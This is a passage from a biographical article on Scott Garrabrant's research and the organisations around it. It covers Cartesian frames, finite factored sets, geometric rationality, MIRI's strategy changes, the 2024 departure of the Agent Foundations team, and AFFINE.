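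In *Cartesian Frames*, a set of slides from October, Garrabrant (2020) then lets the agent see the weather first. This adds two rows, "umbrella only in rain" and "umbrella only in sun", and the agent can now ensure that its umbrella matches the weather. The agent also observes rain, meaning that for any two of its options, it has an option that copies the first if it rains and the second if it does not. Adding a column in which a meteor strikes before the agent is born removes all its control, because it can no longer guarantee even that it has an umbrella.

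One theorem is that an agent with a possible environment can never both control and observe the same thing. Suppose an agent could both control and observe whether it has an umbrella. It would then have the option of acting so as not to have an umbrella if it has one, and so as to have one if it doesn't, but no world is consistent with that option.

*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) presents part of the theory to philosophers. It defines what it means for one agent to be a subagent of another, as a sales department is of a company. The same definition covers a person before and after a promise, since the promise leaves them with fewer options. Because a group has its own set of options, one can ask whether it is rational by the standard applied to its members, and how much damage a member with different aims could do.

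Garrabrant was still dissatisfied with Cartesian frames. In *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021), he told Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, that using a Cartesian frame means assuming that one can vary the agent and the environment independently. He wanted to derive that independence from something simpler.

### Finite factored sets

A partition divides a set into groups so that each element belongs to exactly one. It amounts to a question about the elements, with the groups as the possible answers. For the numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3, "odd or even?" gives the groups {1, 3} and {0, 2}. A factorization is a set of such questions for which every combination of answers fits exactly one element. "Odd or even?" and "below 2?" factorize the four numbers, since only 0 is even and below 2, only 3 is odd and not below 2, and so on. Garrabrant calls the questions in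 a factorization its factors, and a finite factored set is a finite set together with one factorization.

The factors serve as basic facts on which everything else depends. The history of a partition X, written h(X), is the smallest set of factors whose answers settle the answer to X. Garrabrant (2021), in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, uses histories to define both time and a kind of independence:

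- X is before Y if h(X) is contained in h(Y), and strictly before Y if h(Y) also contains something more.
- X and Y are orthogonal if h(X) and h(Y) have no factor in common.

In a 2021 talk, *Finite Factored Sets*, he illustrated this with the Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die by a fixed rule that depends on their neighbors. The starting board determines every later board, so each starting cell can be a factor. A cell's state depends on a block of nine starting cells after one step, and on a block of 25 after two. One cell's state is before another's if its block lies inside the other's, and the two are orthogonal if their blocks do not overlap.

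Nobody can see factors directly in data, so Garrabrant's fundamental theorem links the theory to probability. It states that two partitions are orthogonal exactly when they are independent under every probability distribution that makes the factors independent of one another. The theorem also covers independence given a third partition, with a more complicated definition of history. His proof, about eight pages long, turns events into polynomials and relies on polynomials having only one factorization into irreducible factors.

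With this link, two variables can be enough to infer an order. Suppose X is 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise 0, and Y is a copy of X that an error flips with probability 0.1. Let V be whether X and Y differ. Out of 100 cases, on average, 54 have both equal to 1, 36 have both equal to 0, six have only X equal to 1, and four have only Y equal to 1. X and Y differ in 10% of the cases where X is 1 (six of 60) and 10% of those where X is 0 (four of 40), so X is independent of V. But they differ in about 7% of the cases where Y is 1 (four of 58) and about 14% of those where Y is 0 (six of 42), so Y is not independent of V.

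Garrabrant takes the independence of X and V as a sign that they are orthogonal, which means that h(X) and h(V) share no factor. Y and V together determine X, so every factor in h(X) lies in h(Y) or h(V). None lies in h(V), so h(X) is contained in h(Y). X and Y together determine V, so h(V) is contained in h(Y) by the same reasoning. Since V is uncertain, h(V) has at least one factor, which is in h(Y) but not in h(X). X is therefore strictly before Y. The argument assumes no particular factored set, so it holds for every one that fits the data, including those with unobserved factors.

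### The comparison with Pearl

The computer scientist Judea Pearl had shown how to infer causes from correlations by drawing a graph with variables as points and causes as arrows. In the talk, Garrabrant called this the best thing to happen to our understanding of time since Einstein. But Pearl's method starts from a given list of variables. If the list contains only X and Y and they are correlated, X might cause Y, Y might cause X, or something else might cause both, and the method does not determine which.

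Garrabrant treats every partition as a variable, so "do X and Y differ?" is a variable just as X is. Adding such variables to Pearl's list would not work, because many of them would be fixed functions of the others, and the part of Pearl's theory that infers causes from data alone handles such functions badly. Garrabrant conceded that Pearl can infer some orderings that factored sets cannot, because Pearl assumes more. One commenter on the talk pointed out that statisticians already had a similar method for numerical data: if the errors made in predicting Y from X are independent of X, then Y probably comes after X.

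Choosing variables also means choosing concepts. Suppose a symbol is 0 or 1 and, independently, blue or green. One could describe it by its number and by whether it is "grue", which here means a green 0 or a blue 1. The inference that puts X before Y also puts color before grueness, so it identifies color as the more basic concept. Garrabrant thought this might one day help people work out which concepts a neural network uses, though he had only a proof of concept.

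His main interest was in modeling agents. An agent's prediction of an event affects its choice, which in turn affects the event. If the prediction and the event are one variable, this forms a loop, which Pearl's causal graphs cannot contain. In a factored set, a coarse description of something is never later than a detailed description of it, so a rough prediction can come before the full event.

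### Limits and objections

The theory assumes that there are no numerical coincidences. If X in the example above is 1 with probability 0.5 instead of 0.6, Y is also independent of V. The same argument then puts X before Y and Y before X, so no factored set fits the data. The forum user cousin_it gave the real-life example of whether a person is above the median height and whether they are above the median age. Garrabrant replied that his framework, like Pearl's, is not meant for probabilities of exactly one half. Filan observed in the interview that a computer can output only a countable set of probabilities, and that the assumption seems to rule them all out. To repair this, Garrabrant suggested adding rules of symmetry, under which some factors or answers are interchangeable, but he expected that the fundamental theorem would not carry over unchanged.

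The theory also covers only finite sets. In an endless series of coin tosses, with each toss as a factor, the questions "are they all heads?" and "are they all tails?" both depend on every toss, so they should not count as orthogonal. But if the tosses are independent, a "yes" to at least one of them has probability zero, so the two questions are always independent. The question "are there finitely many heads?" has no history, because the tosses from any point onward are enough to answer it, and there is always a later point to start from. Even for finite sets, Garrabrant did not know whether an algorithm could always decide if an ordering follows from the data.

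cousin_it's main objection was that "before" does not mean what it seems to. Suppose Alice knows the contents of three envelopes, and Bob knows the contents of those three and seven more. Alice's knowledge is then before Bob's, even if Bob opened all ten and told her about three of them afterwards. Now suppose Alice also has a fourth envelope that she keeps secret from Bob. Her knowledge is no longer before his, but becomes so if she later forgets the fourth. Garrabrant partly agreed, and said this was part of the reason he spoke of time and not causality. In his view there is nothing more to Alice's knowledge than the information in it. What she knows after forgetting is therefore a different variable, so it can have a different place in time.

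Asked what a scientist could conclude from such an ordering, he wrote, "I don't have a great answer, which isn't a great sign," but he offered one consequence. If X is before Y, anything orthogonal to Y is also orthogonal to X, so evidence that is useless for learning about Y is also useless for learning about X. This follows from the definitions, but it concerns what can be learned from which evidence, and cousin_it's point was that this can differ from the order of events.

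They also disagreed about physics. Garrabrant accepted that one can factorize the Game of Life in enormously many ways, each with its own "before", but argued that one can still identify the starting state from data. If the starting cells are independent, with no coincidences among their probabilities, later cells may be dependent, even in a reversible game. cousin_it replied that a physical system left alone for long enough looks uncorrelated everywhere, which would produce false orderings. Garrabrant thought such independence would be only approximate. With limited data, however, it can be impossible to tell approximate independence from exact independence.

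### How he works

Paul Christiano, who had discussed logical uncertainty with Garrabrant in 2014, suggested in the same thread that the talk would be easier to follow if it started from Pearl's variables and emphasized sets less. Garrabrant admitted that his presentation had been shaped by his surprise at finding a sequence missing from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, where mathematicians check whether anyone has studied a sequence before. His sequence counts the factorizations of a set of each size. There are four for a set of four elements, 61 for six and 13,638,241 for twelve, but only one when the size is prime. The encyclopedia already had more than 300,000 entries, and he added his in April 2021.

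He told Filan that he is not very scholarly and finds it hard to know what others have done, so he used the encyclopedia as an objective test. The result is good evidence that nobody had counted factorizations, but weaker evidence that the idea was new, since describing things by independent coordinates is a familiar practice.

The surprise was one reason he presented the theory as combinatorics, though Filan thought it could be category theory, a more abstract language for mathematical structures. Garrabrant had worked out much of the category theory version, but he trusted his taste in that field less and kept changing things instead of finishing. The combinatorial version also needs almost no background, and a reader who knows what a set is can follow most of the proofs.

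He described his research as a habit of stepping backwards. Demski built on logical induction, while Garrabrant noticed that it assumes time without explaining it and began to ask what time is. When the pieces of an important idea do not fit together, he goes down one level, though he does not try to reduce everything to its smallest parts. He keeps ideas he knows to be wrong for as long as they produce good thoughts, and once wrote a post applying the color wheel of the card game *Magic: The Gathering* to AI safety. He had spent most of the previous year thinking alone and felt it had gone well, because in the past he had mistakenly averaged his views with those of the people around him.

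### Voting, geometric averages and later work on factored sets

In October 2022 Garrabrant published four posts on voting theory, including one on maximal lotteries. This voting method picks the winner at random, with probabilities chosen so that no candidate or other lottery would beat the chosen lottery in a head-to-head vote. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all by the same margin, each gets a one-third chance. He posted about what he called geometric rationality every day from 21 to 27 November, and once more in December.

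The central idea is to use a different kind of average, the geometric expectation. An even chance of 1 or 4 has an arithmetic expectation of (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5 and a geometric expectation of √(1 × 4) = 2. The geometric expectation is zero if any possible outcome is zero, so someone who maximizes it never gives up everything in one possible outcome to gain more in the others. For example, suppose a gambler is 60% sure of heads and can bet at even odds. Staking everything on every toss maximizes the gambler's expected money but almost certainly ends in ruin. Maximizing the geometric expectation means staking 20% of the gambler's money each time.

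Garrabrant favors the geometric average for combining parties that each have a claim, such as several people or the competing hypotheses in one mind, and the arithmetic average for each party's own expectations. This conflicts with the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms of rational choice, as he acknowledges in a post titled *Geometric Rationality is Not VNM Rational*. Suppose a couple must choose between two cities, and each partner values a different city at 1 and the other at 0. Either city has a geometric average of 0 across the couple. A coin toss gives each partner an expectation of ½, so its geometric average is ½. The toss therefore ranks above both cities, but the axioms do not allow a gamble to rank above all of its outcomes.

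Other people also worked on factored sets, mostly on removing the restriction to finite sets. *Countably Factored Spaces* allows an infinite list of factors, but its author could prove only half of the fundamental theorem, that orthogonality implies independence. The same post credits Filan with extending all of Garrabrant's results to countable sets with finitely many factors. In November 2023, Matthias G. Mayer published a forum post on the fundamental theorem for measurable spaces, which include continuous quantities.

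By the end of 2024 the theory had been renamed factored space models and had a justification that does not depend on time. When some variables are fixed functions of others, generally no causal graph shows exactly the right independences, but a factored space can represent both the functions and the independences. In July 2025 Mayer, in *A Theory of Structural Independence*, defined history for any family of random quantities. He proved that these histories determine exactly which independences follow from assuming that the family is independent. His theory covers independence that comes from structure, not from particular numbers, so it leaves open what to do with coincidences like the probability of one half.

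## Posts at MIRI, its changes of strategy and the departure of 2024

Garrabrant worked for eight and a half years as a researcher at MIRI, which changed its strategy for making AI safe several times. MIRI described its history in its strategy update of January 2024. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded it in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky decided that he had been wrong, and around 2003 the organization turned to alignment. From about 2006 to 2012 it mostly tried to build communities of people concerned with existential risk. In 2013 it shifted its focus to agent foundations, which was still its priority when it hired Garrabrant.

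### Two research programs, 2013–2018

The team was growing when he joined. In a public question session in October 2016, MIRI said it had added Fallenstein and Soares as researchers in 2014, and Patrick LaVictoire, Taylor, Critch and Garrabrant in 2015. Demski and Bárász had agreed to join, and MIRI hoped to reach 13 to 17 researchers. Malo Bourgon, then its chief operating officer, said that a research fellow held a permanent full-time post, roughly like a faculty position, while an assistant research fellow had a term of one or two years. As a member of the full-time team, Garrabrant was presumably a research fellow.

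By then Taylor was leading a separate program on aligning systems built with machine learning, and the researchers divided their time between it and the agent foundations agenda of 2014. She said she would find it hard to think about alignment without considering how one might use feedback to train a learning system to do good things. Soares saw the new program as the natural result of hiring people with their own views of the problem, not as a change of strategy. But by April 2017 Taylor was working independently, and MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) put the machine learning problems under "other".

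According to the same plans, Soares had been forecasting how much progress MIRI would make each year in each area of research, and Garrabrant took over in 2018. The scale runs from 1 (limited progress) to 5 (sizable). In the table, the first number is the progress Soares and Garrabrant judged MIRI had made, and the number in brackets is the forecast.

| Area | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
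| Embedded world-models | 5 (3) | 5 (5) | 2 (2) | (3) |
| Decision theory | 3 (3) | 3 (3) | 3 (3) | (3) |
| Robust delegation | 3 (3) | 4 (3) | 4 (1) | (2) |
| Subsystem alignment | – | – | – | (2) |
| Other | – | – | – | (2) |

Embedded world-models include logical uncertainty, so the two highest scores cover the years that led to logical induction. MIRI pointed out that the forecasts look more accurate here than they were, because robust delegation merges three older categories whose errors partly cancel. For 2016, Soares had predicted a 1 for reasoning about smarter reasoners and a 3 for making systems tolerant of errors, but the actual scores were 4 and 1. The scores also leave out research that MIRI did not expect to publish soon, which was a large part of its work by 2018.

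### New directions and default secrecy, 2017–2020

In 2017 MIRI shifted its main effort to projects that relied heavily on engineering. Soares (2018), in *2018 Update*, described them only in outline. They came from ideas of Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares. One aim was to find an alternative to gradient descent (the small repeated corrections that train neural networks) that would be easier to understand and align. The projects could use good software engineers as well as the unusual kind of mathematician that agent foundations had needed. Embedded agency remained a major focus.

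Both kinds of work aimed at what Soares called deconfusion, which meant becoming able to think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense. For example, a ten-year-old who hears that infinity plus eight is still infinity may ask what happens if one subtracts infinity from both sides. The best mathematicians of 1700 were confused about this too, but later ones worked out better concepts that students can now simply learn. Soares saw logical induction as progress of this kind. Engineers could not use it, but a few years earlier MIRI could not have written down any such theory.

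*2018 Update* also announced that MIRI would keep most of its results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them. One reason was that nobody can tell in advance where a basic insight will lead. Interval arithmetic, which tracks the possible error in a calculation, makes computing more reliable but never faster, so publishing a discovery like that would be harmless. But probability theory became central to the development of machine learning, and if a theory of alignment turned out to be more like probability theory, it might help people build dangerous systems sooner. Soares added that researchers who worried about this were holding back from having ideas at all, and reported thinking more freely in closed sessions. He expected the policy to speed up research overall, though he admitted that MIRI would find it harder to recruit, get less feedback from outsiders, and give donors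 less to judge it by.

Garrabrant continued to publish under this policy. He and Demski had just posted "Embedded Agency", and Cartesian frames followed in 2020. That December, in *2020 Updates and Strategy*, MIRI named as its two most interesting pieces of public work that year Cartesian frames and Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism, a theory of reasoners whose hypotheses may not include the truth. MIRI cautioned that its public work was not representative of its research as a whole.

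The update's main news was that the directions begun in 2017 had, in Soares's words, "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in them to keep them as their main focus. Soares did not know whether they had failed because of poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. Some of the staff on these projects left MIRI, some tried to rescue the work, and others moved on to new experiments.

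Agent foundations research outlasted the program that had replaced it as MIRI's main effort, but it did not regain its old priority. During 2021 and 2022, while MIRI's leaders looked for a better plan, the Agent Foundations team stayed the same size and MIRI did not try to expand it.

### Garrabrant's reasons and doubts

Garrabrant opened his 2021 talk *Finite Factored Sets* by explaining his motives. He wanted above all to reduce existential risk, so he tried to work out how to align advanced AI, and to that end he tried to become less confused about intelligence, optimization and agency. His main strategy was to develop a theory of agents embedded in the environment they are optimizing, which led him to "a bunch of weird math and philosophy".

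When Filan asked him that year how factored sets would help to reduce the risk, Garrabrant said he had opinions "in both directions" about whether such research was useful. Sometimes he felt it would not help and he should do something else. At other times he worked on a more direct question and found he could not say anything intelligent about it without first solving the problems he was already studying.

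His example was myopic AI systems, which optimize for what is close at hand and do not look far ahead. Garrabrant's colleague Evan Hubinger had written about such systems, and Garrabrant thought they could be very useful if people understood them properly. But to say what myopia means, he wanted a better notion of time and of the boundary between an agent and its environment. Filan suggested simply building a system that optimizes only for the next ten seconds of physical time. Garrabrant replied that nobody can inspect a system and tell whether it is doing that, because in general nobody can tell what a system is optimizing for.

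He then corrected himself, saying he had brought in time by mistake. His original thought about myopia had been more about counterfactuals, or what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, and about where the agent ends. He felt that the example still worked. With the correction, it supports research on embedded agency in general better than research on factored sets, which are a theory of time.

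Garrabrant also worked so abstractly because he thought abstract work could have far-reaching consequences that nobody planned. He saw a sign of this when he stumbled on a possible way to identify good concepts while thinking about time and decisions. However, research that proves useful by accident is hard to schedule, and MIRI's leaders were increasingly worried about time.

### The turn to policy, 2023–2024

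MIRI (2024) wrote in its end-of-year update that it began to scale back alignment research in late 2020 and 2021 and to move towards public awareness and governance in 2023. It gave its reasons in the January 2024 strategy update. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of the staff more than they expected. In a fall 2023 poll of most of MIRI's researchers, the median forecast was that artificial general intelligence was nine years away. Politicians and the public had also been more receptive to warnings of extinction than MIRI had thought possible.

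Bourgon, by then chief executive, listed three objectives: an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, communication with a broad audience, and research. He expected the first two to take priority. According to a footnote, Soares and Yudkowsky believed that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of intelligence, but should first find ways to enhance human minds and then have the enhanced humans work out alignment.

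Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research, added a dissent. She thought that research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term, and that its experience with agent foundations could produce theoretical frameworks for regulation. MIRI was hiring researchers again, this time for the technical side of AI governance. Harlan Stewart of the communications team reported in MIRI's April newsletter that Thiergart and Peter Barnett were starting a group in this field, which they hoped to expand to five to eight people by the end of the year.

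### The departure

In its June 2024 newsletter, MIRI announced that the Agent Foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month and that its members would continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky had set up the team and sponsored it within MIRI. As AI advanced, they had become increasingly pessimistic that this type of work would yield significant results in time and had turned to other priorities.

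The leadership considered at least two alternatives: giving the team a new focus, or making it an independent group under MIRI's fiscal sponsorship, an arrangement in which a nonprofit receives and administers donations for a project without its own legal entity. The group would have had its own restricted funds, as another research group, AI Impacts, did. In the newsletter, MIRI did not explain why it rejected these options, saying only that parting ways "made the most sense". It praised the team for "stellar work" and for making a true attempt at one of the most crucial challenges facing humanity.

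Lack of money does not seem to have forced the decision. In December MIRI expected to end the year with $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years.

Garrabrant is the only team member the newsletter names, but it gives him no title and does not identify a leader. Filan had introduced him in 2021 simply as a researcher at MIRI. It is therefore unclear whether he ever formally led the team.

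In August, Demski (2024) wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that MIRI had "eliminated" the team, a blunter description than the newsletter's. He had been out of a job for a little over a month. Discussions about the decision had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year, and applying for grants and jobs had taken more. He had not yet secured funding, so he invited readers to support him directly through monthly donations.

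People inside and outside MIRI had advised Demski to carry on with roughly the same research, and he planned to do so. His main question was when one intelligence can trust another. For example, an AI system that can rewrite itself has to decide whether to trust the version it is about to create. Demski wanted to find conditions under which the system would preserve the properties that make it safe.

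Demski also criticized secret research. He accepted that some work, roughly research on dangerous AI capabilities, should stay private, but years of secrecy at MIRI had left him feeling burned out. There had always been an idea that "something would happen" if the researchers found something good enough, but he had never understood what. He had the impression that secrecy slows research considerably by removing feedback; Soares had predicted the opposite in 2018. Neither man offered a measurement, but Demski was writing after several years under the policy, while Soares had only early experience of it. Demski wanted to work more openly from then on and had begun to hold some of his research calls in public.

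### The argument over the decision

Readers of the newsletter disagreed about whether MIRI had been right. One asked why an organization that wanted to halt AI would not at least fiscally sponsor this research, since the point of a halt is to gain time to solve the problem. Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that it still sponsored some alignment research and expected to sponsor more, but that its leadership did not have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it. Bensinger thought it was good that the research existed. His answer explains why MIRI would not spend its own money on the team, but it is a less convincing reason to reject fiscal sponsorship, under which other donors could have paid.

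Another reader at first thought the decision was a serious mistake and drafted an open letter against it. This reader dropped the letter after talking to the team and concluding that the researchers would be better off in an organization that believed in their work, where they could raise their own money and set their own agenda. A third reader said that MIRI could now campaign more boldly, and that the researchers might find it easier to get money from funders who disliked its campaign.

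Independence would help only if the team could find that money and somewhere to work. The reader who had drafted the letter was already helping to look for a fiscal sponsor, but reported that the team had not agreed on a leader or an agenda. Someone else replied that the team did not need an agenda yet and should start with an umbrella organization for individual researchers.

### AFFINE and the years since

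Such an organization, AFFINE (Agent Foundations Field Network), was formed and applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund on behalf of several former MIRI researchers. A person involved said that it received only relatively small amounts and that individuals would probably have to keep applying separately. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) recommends $165,000 for AFFINE's technical research and $79,000 for its algorithm design work, together less than 1% of the $34.33 million recommended in that round. MIRI's own share was $1,607,000, most of it conditional on matching donations. The announcement does not name the researchers AFFINE's money was to support.

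By 2026 AFFINE had become mainly a place for teaching. It held a month-long alignment seminar in the Czech Republic for thirty participants, most with a background in science or mathematics. AFFINE wrote in a retrospective that it wanted them to think about the foundations of the problem without pressure to produce results. They learned mostly by teaching one another, with an app that showed who was willing to explain which topic. In the retrospective's composite account of a typical day, a participant arranges a lesson on geometric rationality, the subject of Garrabrant's 2022 posts.

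Demski was one of the mentors and gave a remote talk on Goodhart's law. In a later funding request, AFFINE said it planned a second seminar for January and hoped eventually to offer longer fellowships and create research organizations. Its core team of three wanted to pay themselves the minimum wage for two months while they prepared.

Garrabrant does not appear in AFFINE's list of mentors or in the fund's list of grants. MIRI's newsletter said only that he and the others would continue independently, and Demski's account of his search for money covers only himself. None of these documents shows where Garrabrant worked in 2025 and 2026, who funded him or what he worked on.
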